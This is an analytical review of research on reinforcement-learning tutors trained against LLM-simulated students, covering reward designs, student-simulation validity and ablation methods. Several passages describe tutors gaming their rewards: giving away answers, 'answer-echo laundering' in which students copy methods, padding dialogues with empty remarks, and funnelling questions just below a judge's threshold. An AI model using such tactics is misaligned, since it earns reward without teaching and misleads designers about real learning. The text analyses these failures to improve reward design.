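A conversational tutor needs a simulated student that can read and reply, usually a language model. The designer then no longer specifies how the student learns. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling simulated students from E0 to E4. At E0 the designer has not specified what the student knows or how that changes, and at E4 data from human learners determine both. A model simply told to act like a student is at E0.

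A language model playing a student can get a problem wrong because it can't solve it or because it is imitating someone who can't. If a weak model can't solve the problem, a hint that fixes its error supplies something it lacked, although its gaps may not resemble a child's. A strong model that imitates confusion can already solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: a language model can't "unknow" what it has learned, and its expertise affects even how it plays a beginner.

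Prompting a language model to act like a weaker student is not enough to make it behave like one. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier work in which such prompts lowered a model's performance but didn't reliably reproduce learners' errors. In interviews summarised in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students used uniformly complex language, showed little emotion, and did well on tasks even when prompted to show low proficiency.

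*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulated and real students turn by turn, using online conversations between tutors and middle-school students. One of the simulated students was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used to train their tutor. When the real student made an error, this simulated student made the same error only 2.2% of the time. Giving it a summary of how the real student behaved in that conversation raised the figure to 18.7%. Much smaller models fine-tuned on real dialogues reproduced 5% to 8% of errors, but they were better at predicting what kind of move the student would make, such as giving an answer or asking for information (up to 68%, against 50% for the basic prompt).

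A tutor could learn a lot from a simulated student that made common mistakes, even if it couldn't predict a particular student's next one. But the prompted students also gave too many correct answers overall, which would mislead a tutor about how much help people need.

Other comparisons are more favourable. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, includes a system whose simulated data correlated at 0.72 with data from real students. *ParaStudent* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on students' successive drafts from a programming course matched real student code more closely than prompted models did, though all the data came from that one course. Neither result shows that a simulated student learns from teaching as a person would.

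### Students that learn too easily

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated students respond to the content of a tutor's feedback or merely to being corrected. Seven language models were each given a wrong answer to defend, then one of three kinds of feedback. The feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. The Selective Flip Score is the rate at which models corrected their answer after the first kind of feedback, minus the average rate after the other two.

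With a basic prompt on arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after feedback on the wrong misconception, and 73% after being told only that it was wrong. Its score was therefore 0.10, and other models also scored close to zero. The test is somewhat harsh, because the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Real students also sometimes find their own mistake when a teacher says "try again", so a perfect score of 1 may not be realistic.

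Still, a tutor trained on this student has almost no incentive to diagnose misconceptions, even if the designer considers diagnosis the core of good teaching. If the tutor earns 1 point for a corrected answer, diagnosing the right misconception instead of a wrong one raises its expected reward from 0.89 to 0.91. Even with about 450 conversations of each kind, that difference would only equal its standard error.

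Giving simulated students more information about the real student may not be enough to fix this. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues gave their simulated students the full transcript of the real student's lesson, but in pilot runs the simulated students still learned unrealistically well. Training helps more, and Do and colleagues raised the Selective Flip Score by as much as 0.56 by fine-tuning on examples of students who change their answer only when the feedback fits.

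Some measures of quality can reward simulated students that learn too easily. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated students on the records of individual chess players, writers of English as a second language, and mathematics students. It scored responsiveness by how often the simulated student reached the correct answer after guidance. In mathematics, its students scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.71. But a language model wrote the guidance for chess and mathematics, so there was no record of real students responding to it.

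### No lasting memory, and only one student

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays the student, so whatever it has learned is text in the conversation. Within a lesson it can use all of that text, which makes it much like the student in PedagoReLearn, but it forgets everything when the conversation ends. Spaced practice therefore has no value within a lesson or between lessons. Short episodes add to the problem. EDUARDO, the tutor described in the next section, stopped fading its help when trained on single-problem episodes.

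Yuan and colleagues recommend combining the language model with an explicit record of what the student knows and a rule for how that knowledge changes, as in knowledge tracing. The designer would then have to choose a rate of forgetting, as in the vocabulary models, but others could see and test that choice. Yang and colleagues leave retention and forgetting to future work.

A tutor trained with a single frozen student can also learn whatever happens to work on that model, such as a phrase that reliably prompts it to recalculate. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

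Yang and colleagues showed that changing the simulated student can change what a tutor learns. They trained the same chess tutor with either GPT-5.4 or their own model as the student, and rewarded the tutor when the student's next move improved. Competitive players then rated the tutor's advice.

| Tutor | Advice without misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
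| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The differences between the last two rows come only partly from the simulated student. The StudentSim reward also included a term for teaching style and a penalty for misdescribing the board, and the largest improvements were in personalisation and accuracy. The difference in guidance was smaller, and the study had only 74 annotations.

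One safeguard is to test the tutor with a simulated student that wasn't used in training, as Wei and colleagues did. This can catch strategies that work on only one model. But all seven models that Do and colleagues tested corrected themselves almost regardless of the feedback's content, so a tutor that never learned to diagnose misconceptions could do well with any of them. As with the fractions tutor, the test needs a student model that doesn't have the same flaw as the one used in training, such as a model trained to keep its misconceptions.

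## Two reward designs for language-model tutors and their results

Two tutoring systems from ETH Zurich use the same simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model whose weights stay fixed. Both take their problems from BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues test the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the conversation still in view. Macina and colleagues, who call the earlier system TutorRL and their own EDUARDO, test it on a new problem and hide everything the tutor wrote. The tutors start from different models, so the reward can't explain every difference between their results.

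### TutorRL's penalty for rejected teaching

TutorRL scores a whole dialogue with

r = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0).

The solve rate is the share of the student's eight attempts after the dialogue that are correct. An LLM judge reads the dialogue four times, twice to check whether the tutor gave away the answer and twice to check for poor style, such as long messages or a tutor who does most of the talking. A single rejection triggers the penalty. A few smaller terms deal with format, and one of them adds 0.1 for ending the dialogue before the turn limit, which is nearly as much as one more correct attempt adds (0.125).

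The penalty λ is subtracted from the reward when the judge rejects a dialogue, and is measured in units of solve rate. At λ = 0.5, telling the student the answer still increases the reward, despite a rejection, if it adds more than four correct attempts out of eight. When λ is above 1, a dialogue that is certain to be rejected can't increase the reward, because the solve rate can't rise by more than 1. Raising λ further can still change which hints are worth using, because judges are inconsistent. For example, a style of hint that raises the solve rate by 0.12 and is rejected one time in ten is worth using at λ = 1, where the expected penalty is 0.10, but not at λ = 1.5, where it is 0.15.

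Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with six values of λ. They also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected dialogue gets a reward of −λ regardless of the solve rate, and a version that leaves the solve rate out of the reward.

| Training | Gain in solve rate (points) | Answer handover | Teaching-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
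| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, with private reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| Penalty only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The smallest penalty, λ = 0.5, produced most of the reduction in handover. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered handover by 64 points and the gain in solve rate by only 5 points.

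After that, the results are not monotone in the penalty. Handover rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when the penalty went up from 0.75 to 1.0, and the student did better at 1.25 than at either 0.75 or 1.0. The choice of test problems is unlikely to explain this, because with 500 test dialogues per tutor, the 7.8-point gap in handover is about three and a half times its standard error. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The table gives only one figure per setting, so anyone who uses it to choose λ is partly selecting a run that happened to turn out well.

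The way training compares dialogues may add to the irregularity. If the judge rejects all eight dialogues in a group, every reward falls by the same λ, and the penalty cancels out when the program subtracts the group's mean. Training then favours the rejected dialogue with the highest solve rate, which may well be the one that gave away the most. The hard version avoids this problem because eight rejected dialogues all earn −λ and cause no update. At λ = 1.0, the tutor trained with the hard version gave away the answer in 5.3% of dialogues, against 18.4% for the ordinary version, but each version was run only once, so the difference may have another cause.

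The tutor trained without the solve rate in its reward rarely revealed any of the solution, but it also rarely helped. Its students gained 7.6 points, less than students of the untrained tutor. Yet its teaching-quality score was 3.9, the same as for the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, whose students gained 25.3 points. The score comes from a model that rates the tutor's messages, and these ratings evidently don't distinguish a tutor that helps from one that only sounds like a good teacher.

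Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the sweep as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But some of that success may come from copying from the conversation, and Wei and colleagues raise the same objection. The drop in gain from 36.2 to 21.2 points may therefore mean that the student learned less or that it had less to copy.

A dialogue from the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance, shows how much a penalty of this kind can miss. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number they entered was therefore 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor tells the student that the original number must be 9² and asks what 9² is. It then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student says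 81, which is wrong, and the tutor congratulates it on working this out alone, although the tutor had done the only step that needed thought.

### EDUARDO's test on a new problem

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the tutor could no longer raise the score by telling the student the answer. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. The model then solved each variant without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers agreed. This gave them 8,671 pairs of problems. The tutor teaches one problem in each pair, and the student takes the test on the other.

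The student attempts the test problem 16 times before tutoring, to measure its starting success rate, and 16 times afterwards. During the later attempts, it sees the tutoring conversation with every tutor message replaced by "(hidden)", so only its own messages can help it.

Two pass-or-fail gates cover what the test can't. For each gate a judge model votes three times, and the majority decides.

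- **Handover.** A dialogue fails if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the solution so that only arithmetic remains. Putting the step into a question doesn't help. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.
- **Correctness.** A dialogue fails if the tutor makes a mathematical error or leaves a student's error standing. This gate also fails a tutor that asks the student to repeat its words or never engages with the problem, so it covers more than its name suggests.

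The learning gain g is computed from the student's success rates on the test problem before the dialogue (pre) and after it (post). If the student improved, g is the normalised gain described earlier, (post − pre) / (1 − pre). Otherwise, g is the raw gain, post − pre.

The reward is then

- −0.2 if either gate fails;
- g × e if both gates pass and g is positive;
- g if both gates pass and g is zero or negative.

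The factor e lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the tutor writes or reasons at length. It applies only to positive gains, so a tutor can't earn a reward just by being brief.

As a side effect, the fixed penalty can make failing a gate score higher than passing both. A lesson that passes both gates but leaves the student 0.3 worse off scores −0.3, while a lesson that fails a gate scores −0.2 however badly the student does. A tutor that leaves its student more than 0.2 worse off would therefore score higher if it also gave away the answer. This requires a student that starts above 0.2, and the average starting rate is 0.28, so the case is probably rare.

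### One dialogue under both rewards

One test problem gives m as a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. Because m is a root, m² − 2m equals 7, so the answer is 8 and there is no need to find m. The paired problem gives r as a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10, which is 14 by the same reasoning. Before tutoring, the student gets the second problem right in 6 of 16 attempts, a rate of 0.375. The dialogue below and its scores are invented.

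The student starts with the quadratic formula and gets stuck on the square roots. The tutor asks what it means for m to be a root, and the student writes m² − 2m − 7 = 0. The tutor asks whether any part of that line resembles the expression in the question. The student notices that m² − 2m equals 7 and concludes that the answer is 7 + 1 = 8. The tutor asks why finding m was unnecessary, and the student explains that the equation already gives the value of the only part of the expression that contains m.

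Both gates pass because the student tried first and took every step itself. During the test, the tutor's three questions are hidden, but the student's line about m² − 2m and its explanation remain visible. Suppose the student now solves the new problem in 10 of 16 attempts, or 0.625. The gain is (0.625 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.4, and since the questions were short, the reward is also 0.4.

A lecture would have lowered the reward. The discount applies to messages longer than 150 tokens, and a 300-token message counts at half value. If the tutor writes three 50-token questions and one 300-token lecture, e is (150 + 150) / 450, or about 0.67, and the reward falls to 0.27.

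The tutor could instead explain the whole solution, and the student might then reply only "OK, 8" or write the explanation out again. The table is based on the assumptions that the student would solve the original problem in 7 of 8 attempts after working out the answer and in all 8 after hearing it, and that TutorRL's judge rejects both dialogues in which the tutor explains.

| Dialogue | TutorRL, λ = 0 | TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | EDUARDO without gates | EDUARDO |
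|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student works it out | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tutor explains, student replies "OK, 8" | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tutor explains, student writes it out again | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Hiding the tutor's words removes the reward for simply telling the student a method, but the tutor can still earn reward if the student copies the method, because it is then in the student's own message and carries over to the new problem. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and call it "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors filled the conversation with empty remarks and were rewarded for gains the student made on its own.

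### Results with each condition removed

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part of the design at a time. The last two columns show results on real tutoring conversations from two collections, MathDial and Eedi. The tutor writes the next message at the midpoint of a conversation, and a separate model compares it with the human teacher's message.

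| Reward | Simulated gain | Handover | Teaching (1–5) | Preferred to teacher, MathDial | Preferred to teacher, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% | 74% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% | 59% |

The simulated gain, which training was meant to raise, is practically the same in every row, but the tutors behave very differently. Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often, and the judge rated its teaching almost a full point lower.

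The low handover rate in the last row is not a real improvement. That tutor's private reasoning often ran past its length limit, so 40% of its dialogues broke off early and 27% of its messages reached the student empty, which meant they couldn't give anything away. Macina and colleagues mark the row as unreliable, and it doesn't give a good estimate of how much hiding the tutor's words affects handover.

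They conclude that the gates control handover, while the new problem improves how well the tutor's teaching carries over to other benchmarks. But the new problem seems to affect handover too. The tutor trained without it still had both gates, yet its handover rate was 16 points higher than under the full reward, and the confidence intervals don't overlap (43–52% and 27–35%). This is probably because a retest on the same problem rewards the tutor for getting the answer to the student. A student message that says only "OK, 8" is no help with the new problem but gives away the old one, so retesting on the old one encourages the handover that the gates are meant to prevent. The "without the gates" row is also hard to interpret, because it drops both gates at once, and the ban on dictating to the student is part of the correctness gate.

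Each row comes from one training run at one model size. The confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, and neighbouring settings in the TutorRL sweep differed by 8 points of handover in the wrong direction. The doubling from 31% to 61% would probably recur in a second run, but the difference between 31% and 47% is less certain to. A later section covers the general limits of such leave-one-out tests.

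### Why the tutor kept telling when telling earned nothing extra

A test that doesn't reward telling doesn't necessarily get rid of it, because group-relative training gives dialogues that earn the same reward no advantage over one another. If the tutor tells in ten of a group's 16 dialogues and teaches in the other six, and both kinds earn 0.24 on average, the updates push the tutor neither towards telling nor away from it. EDUARDO's training also has no term that pulls the tutor back towards a reference model, but if the model already tended to answer questions, such a term would only have preserved that tendency.

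With the gates, the ten telling dialogues earn −0.2 each. The group mean drops to about −0.04, and the advantages become roughly −0.8 for telling and +1.3 for teaching, so training now shifts the tutor toward teaching. The size of the penalty isn't critical, because the reward no longer gives any credit for telling. Macina and colleagues used the same −0.2 for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters, whereas TutorRL's λ had to outweigh what the tutor gained by giving the answer.

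The explanation is sound, but the 4B results support it less strongly than they appear to. Removing the gates makes the tutor give away the solution in only 30 more dialogues per hundred. Even if this lowered the gain in each of them by 0.2, the average would fall by just 0.06, which a comparison with intervals this wide could miss. Qwen3-14B provides better evidence. Before training, it gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues, and its students gained 0.19. Training with the full reward cut that rate to 32%, but the gain barely changed, at 0.21.

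It is also unclear whether the 4B tutor without gates learned to give away answers during training or already did so beforehand and never stopped. The untrained 4B model had a measured handover rate of 17%, but 70% of its messages were empty, so this rate doesn't show how often it would have given away answers if every message had contained text.

Students of that nearly silent model still gained 0.10, which is 40% of the gain under the full reward. Apparently, a student that has written out an attempt at one problem does better on a similar one even with little help. Macina and colleagues therefore consider the simulated gain a poor way to rank tutors and rely on outside benchmarks. Small tutors clearly improved on these benchmarks, but results for the largest were mixed. After training, the share of the 27B tutor's messages that the separate model rated better than the human teacher's rose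 from 82% to 89% on MathDial but fell from 84% to 82% on Eedi.

### Why TutorRL's handover rate differs between the papers

A handover rate of 31% is higher than TutorRL's 5.4%, but when Macina and colleagues ran TutorRL through their own evaluation, it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues.

| | TutorRL's evaluation | EDUARDO's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.3% | 92.9% |
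| TutorRL | 5.4% to 25.1%, for λ of 0.5 or more | 82.8% |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Longest dialogue | 16 turns | 22 turns |

One possible cause is the checkpoint, the saved version of the model. The later evaluation used the tutor that the group released publicly, and its model card, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, doesn't list λ. A tutor trained with λ = 0 would fit the 83% figure quite well, but the released tutor probably did have a penalty. It gave away somewhat less than the untrained model in the later evaluation, whereas the λ = 0 tutor gave away far more than the untrained model in the original one.

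The checkpoint can't be the main cause, because the rate also more than tripled for the untrained model, which is the same in both papers. The researchers changed how they ran and graded the dialogues.

The definition of handover changed a great deal between TutorRL and EDUARDO. TutorRL's judge checks whether the tutor gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the solution without involving the student. A tutor that gives the solution away piece by piece, with a small question after each piece, can pass. Under EDUARDO's gate, a tutor fails if it names the key method too early, even in a question, and the later evaluation presumably applies the same standard. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues offered the calculator dialogue as good guidance, but it would fail EDUARDO's correctness gate for its wrong answer and probably the handover gate as well,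 because the tutor took the key step and left the student to work out 9².

The judge model, the tutor's instructions and the maximum dialogue length also changed, and a longer dialogue gives the tutor more chances to reveal something. Grading one set of transcripts under both definitions would show how much each change matters, but neither team reports doing so.

The size of TutorRL's improvement also depends on how handover is defined. At λ = 0.75, training cut handover by nearly two thirds in the original evaluation. In the later evaluation, the released tutor's rate was only about a tenth below the untrained model's. TutorRL may have learned to avoid little beyond what its judge counted as handover. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues evaluated the tutor with a different judge model from the one used in training, which guards against the quirks of one model but not against a lenient definition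 that both models follow.

Handover rates can therefore be compared only within one evaluation. In EDUARDO's evaluation, the rates are 83% for TutorRL, 31% for the 4B tutor and 9% for the 27B tutor, the same as for the 27B tutor's untrained starting model. Wei and colleagues' 12.9% comes from TutorRL's evaluation, so it can be compared with the 5.4% to 25.1% above.

### Which teaching moves the reward produced

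EDUARDO's reward does not specify any particular way of teaching, apart from what the gates forbid, so Macina and colleagues treat the moves that became more common as the optimiser's "discovery". They measured these moves with TutorMoments, the benchmark from *When Help is Unhelpful*, in which a model takes over a real tutoring session at a point that experienced teachers marked as important. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the tutor's moves into the benchmark's 13 categories. The figures are for the 27B tutor, before and after training, over 100 such sessions.

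| Move | Before | After | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% | Forced by the handover gate |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% | Mostly forced by the gate |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% | Partly what the gates left over |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% | Paid for indirectly |
| Praise and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% | Inherited |

The gate penalises supplying answers, so the tutor did not have to discover that it should supply fewer. The case of explaining is less clear. The gate allows a tutor to name a method after the student has tried, or to demonstrate it on another example. But hiding the tutor's words also makes an explanation worthless unless the student writes it down, and a long explanation incurs the length discount.

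Some of the rise in the other moves follows from the drop in explaining and supplying answers, which together fell from 34% of the tutor's moves before training to 6% afterwards. If the other moves had all grown in proportion, guiding questions would have reached 33% and requests for justification 12.8%. They actually reached 41.4% and 21.8%, so proportional growth leaves 8 or 9 points of each increase unexplained.

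The extra growth in guiding questions may not be an improvement, because the benchmark's definition of this category includes "funnelling", in which the tutor asks one leading question after another until only one reply is possible. The handover gate is meant to prevent funnelling. The tutor may be asking better questions, or it may have learned how leading a question can be before the judge flags it.

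Requests for justification are the best candidate for a discovery, because hints and analogies would also have passed the gates, yet training favoured this move. But both the reward and the tutor's instructions encouraged it. Only the student's own writing is kept for the test, and asking "why?" is an easy way to make a student write out its reasoning. Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words because research on learning suggests that students retain what they generate better than what they read. The tutor's training instructions also said that students remember far better what they "put into their own words".

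The starting model was also already using the move, which made up 9% of its moves. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, most models asked for justification 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as human tutors once a prompt explained when to support a student and when to challenge one. A prompt of that kind also produced much of EDUARDO's improvement over the untrained 27B model. It raised the model's score for challenging students at the right moments from 0.31 to 0.60, whereas training without the prompt raised it to 0.44. Training led to a higher score for giving support at the right moments (0.96 against 0.90).

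"Selection" would be a more accurate word than "discovery", which is fair only in the narrow sense that nobody told the optimiser to ask for justification. Of the four earlier explanations for theory-conforming behaviour, the first three apply to some degree, and the fourth was not tested directly. Macina and colleagues analysed the moves of the 27B tutor but removed parts of the reward only for the 4B tutor, so their results don't show whether requests for justification would have become common if the tutor's words had been left visible. Counting the moves of the 4B tutors would be an easy first check, at least for the runs without empty messages.

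Praise and check-ins fit the earlier argument about costless behaviour. The reward neither pays for them nor penalises them, and their share hardly moved.

### How the tutor lost fading

Macina and colleagues attribute the fall of independent work to 0.0% of the tutor's moves to the single-problem horizon. The horizon is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. By their own argument, training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't reduce the reward, and praise survived even though it brought no reward. For independent work to disappear, it must have led to less reward than the alternatives.

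The reward could plausibly have caused this in two ways. First, a dialogue has a limited number of turns, and the student may produce less useful writing in a turn spent working alone than in one spent answering a pointed question. Second, the correctness gate, which was meant to stop tutors from ignoring mistakes, could also have taught this one never to let students work alone. A dialogue fails if a student's error is uncorrected at the end, so leaving a weak student to work alone risks a penalty of 0.2 that constant questioning avoids.

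The measurement exaggerates the loss somewhat. In the benchmark's standard replays, the tutor has little room to give support and then withdraw it, because it writes only three messages and teachers chose starting points where the student needed either support or a challenge. Models are also poor at recognising this family of moves. When Zhang and colleagues compared several models' readings of transcripts with teachers' readings, the models missed about half of the moments in which teachers saw the tutor challenge the student, a category that includes independent work. The move scored at 0.0% may therefore be very rare rather than absent.

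The obvious remedy, training on several problems in a row and testing after the last one, might not be enough with this student. Unlike a person, who can get better at working alone by practising alone, a frozen model carries only the text of the conversation from one problem to the next. Fading would therefore help only if the student wrote something more useful when left alone than when answering questions.

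## Removing reward terms to find out what each one does

An ablation of a reward function retrains the tutor without one of the terms and compares the result with the original tutor. If v stands for the average result of training with a given set of terms, removing one term estimates

v(all terms) − v(all terms except this one).

The difference in results with and without a reward term is the term's effect when all the other terms are present at their chosen weights, with one starting model, one simulated student and one training algorithm. Under other conditions, the same term may have a much larger effect, or none.

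In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to solve a single competition mathematics problem. They started from three versions of the model: the ordinary one, one already trained on the solution, and one trained to avoid it. One reward counted only the final answer, and the other gave partial credit for five intermediate results. The table shows how often each version solved the problem.

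| | Trained on the solution | Ordinary model | Trained to avoid the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit improved the ordinary model by 82 points and the model that had seen the solution by less than 1 point. Researchers who tested only the second model would have concluded that partial credit hardly matters.

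### Designs and the questions they answer

Suppose a tutor's reward can include a penalty for giving away the answer, a bonus for the student's success on the problem just discussed, or both. Students later take a test marked out of 10. They score 2 when the reward has neither term. They also score 2 with the penalty alone, because the tutor says almost nothing, and with the bonus alone, because it dictates the answer. With both terms the tutor has to teach, and the students score 8.

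| Design | Credit for the penalty | Credit for the bonus | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | How much worse is the finished system without this term? |
| Add-one-in | 0 | 0 | Does this term help on its own? |
| Cumulative, penalty first | 0 | 6 | How much did each step add, in the order taken? |
| Full factorial | 3 on average | 3 on average | Does one term's effect depend on the other? |
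| Shapley averaging | 3 | 3 | How should the terms share the total gain? |

The leave-one-out credits add up to 12, although the total gain is only 6, because each term is credited with the whole gain when it takes both terms to produce it. The cumulative design credits all 6 points to whichever term is added last. Only the full factorial, which trains a tutor for every combination, measures how much the terms depend on each other: 8 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 6. This quantity, called the interaction, would be zero if the two effects added up.

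Shapley averaging credits a term with its mean contribution over every order in which the terms could be added. Here the contributions are 0 and 6 points, so the mean is 3. The credits always add up to the total gain, so the method divides it fairly. But it is a poor guide to decisions, because removing a term from this system will not lower the score by 3 points.

Reward terms can also be redundant. If students scored 2 with neither term, 8 with either one and 8 with both, leave-one-out would give each term a credit of 0, because removing only one leaves the score at 8. A designer who dropped both terms because of that result would lower the score to 2.

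Researchers rarely run the full factorial, which tests every combination of reward terms, because it takes so many training runs. With eight terms it takes 256, before any repeats, while removing one term at a time (leave-one-out) takes 9. Wei and colleagues used leave-one-out, as did Macina and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to run the factorial on the two or three terms most likely to interact and hold the rest fixed.

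### PEARL's seven variants

*PEARL* (May 2026) reports a cumulative ablation in which each variant adds or replaces one part of the training method. A model called PEARL-RM scores the resulting dialogues out of 100 on the eight teaching dimensions.

| Variant | Average score | Withholding the answer | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: starting model | 79.6 | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| T2: fine-tuned on example dialogues | 79.4 | 77.4 | 6.9 |
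| T3: same, with a better simulated student in the examples | 81.5 | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| T4: adds reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 74.1 | 16.7 |
| T5: normalises each dimension separately | 91.0 | 84.7 | 16.4 |
| T6: rounds the scores to five levels | 92.1 | 84.7 | 15.0 |
| T7: adds a penalty for long dialogues | 92.9 | 89.3 | 6.9 |

All eight teaching dimensions enter the reward together at T4, and none of these steps removes one, so we can't tell from the table whether the score for emotional support, for example, had any effect.

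The largest gain came at T4, where dialogues also became two and a half times as long. A likely reason is that longer dialogues have more room for the questions and reflection that PEARL-RM rewards, and the reward did not yet penalise length. The penalty at T7 brought dialogues back to 6.9 rounds. It also lowered the score for Socratic guidance from 93.3 to 88.6, which suggests that some of the earlier gain in guidance had come from length. Separate normalisation and rounding were shown to help only in tutors whose dialogues ran for 15 rounds or more. Removing each of them from T7 would test whether they still help in the finished tutor.

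PEARL-RM, a language model fine-tuned on about 803,000 assessments of dialogues by Gemini 3 Pro, also supplied the training reward from T4 onwards. The rise from 81.5 to 92.9 therefore shows mainly that training raised the reward it was optimizing, as in Lee and colleagues' evaluation, which reused the judges from training. The differences between T4, T5 and T6 show which method raised that reward most effectively.

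The evidence for the complete system is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in training, scored the starting model at 69.1 and the finished tutor at 84.2, a slightly larger gain than PEARL-RM measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the same family as the model that labelled PEARL-RM's training data, so it may share some of PEARL-RM's biases. Experienced teachers, who didn't know which tutor was which, preferred the finished tutor in 64% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. On Socratic guidance, however, the gain was only 4.2 points in Gemini's scores, compared with 9.5 in PEARL-RM's. Neither Gemini nor the teachers rated the intermediate variants. Collecting those ratings would take little extra work, since it requires no further training.

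### How normalisation can hide a term or magnify it

PEARL's reward at T4 included withholding the answer as one of its eight dimensions, but the score for that dimension fell from 75.9 to 74.1. The score rose to 84.7 once the program normalised each dimension separately. If the researchers had tested the dimension by removing it from T4, they might well have concluded that it had no effect.

This can happen because of the arithmetic of group-relative training. Suppose a tutor earns 1 if the student succeeds and 0.1 for withholding the answer, and a group of eight dialogues contains two that earn both rewards, two that earn only the first, two that earn only the second, and two that earn neither.

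| Dialogue | Summed reward | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, answer withheld | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Success, answer given | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Failure, answer withheld | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Failure, answer given | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |

When the two reward terms are summed, withholding the answer changes the advantage by only 0.2, and training strongly reinforces successful dialogues that give the answer away. When the terms are normalised separately, they have equal influence and those dialogues get no reinforcement.

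Removing the success term leaves only rewards of 0.1 and 0, which normalise to +1 and −1, so withholding the answer now changes the advantage by 2 instead of 0.2. The ablation therefore makes the remaining term ten times as influential, instead of holding its influence constant as intended. The same thing happens without ablation whenever all eight students succeed, so a term's real weight can change from problem to problem and over the course of training.

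Separate normalisation can give a tiny reward term a large effect. In PEARL, ten extra turns lower a dialogue's top score of 0.9 on some dimension to only about 0.88. But when all eight dialogues have that same top score, their rewards on that dimension differ only because of length. If four are short and four run ten turns longer, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if the long ones had scored 0.1. This probably explains how such a small penalty cut dialogue length by more than half.

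### A reward with no information

A tutor may improve during training for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. Comparing the trained tutor with the starting model can't rule this out, because any training may change the length, confidence and formatting of its messages. The appropriate control is a tutor trained for just as long with a reward that carries no information about its behaviour. None of the tutoring ablations described so far includes this control.

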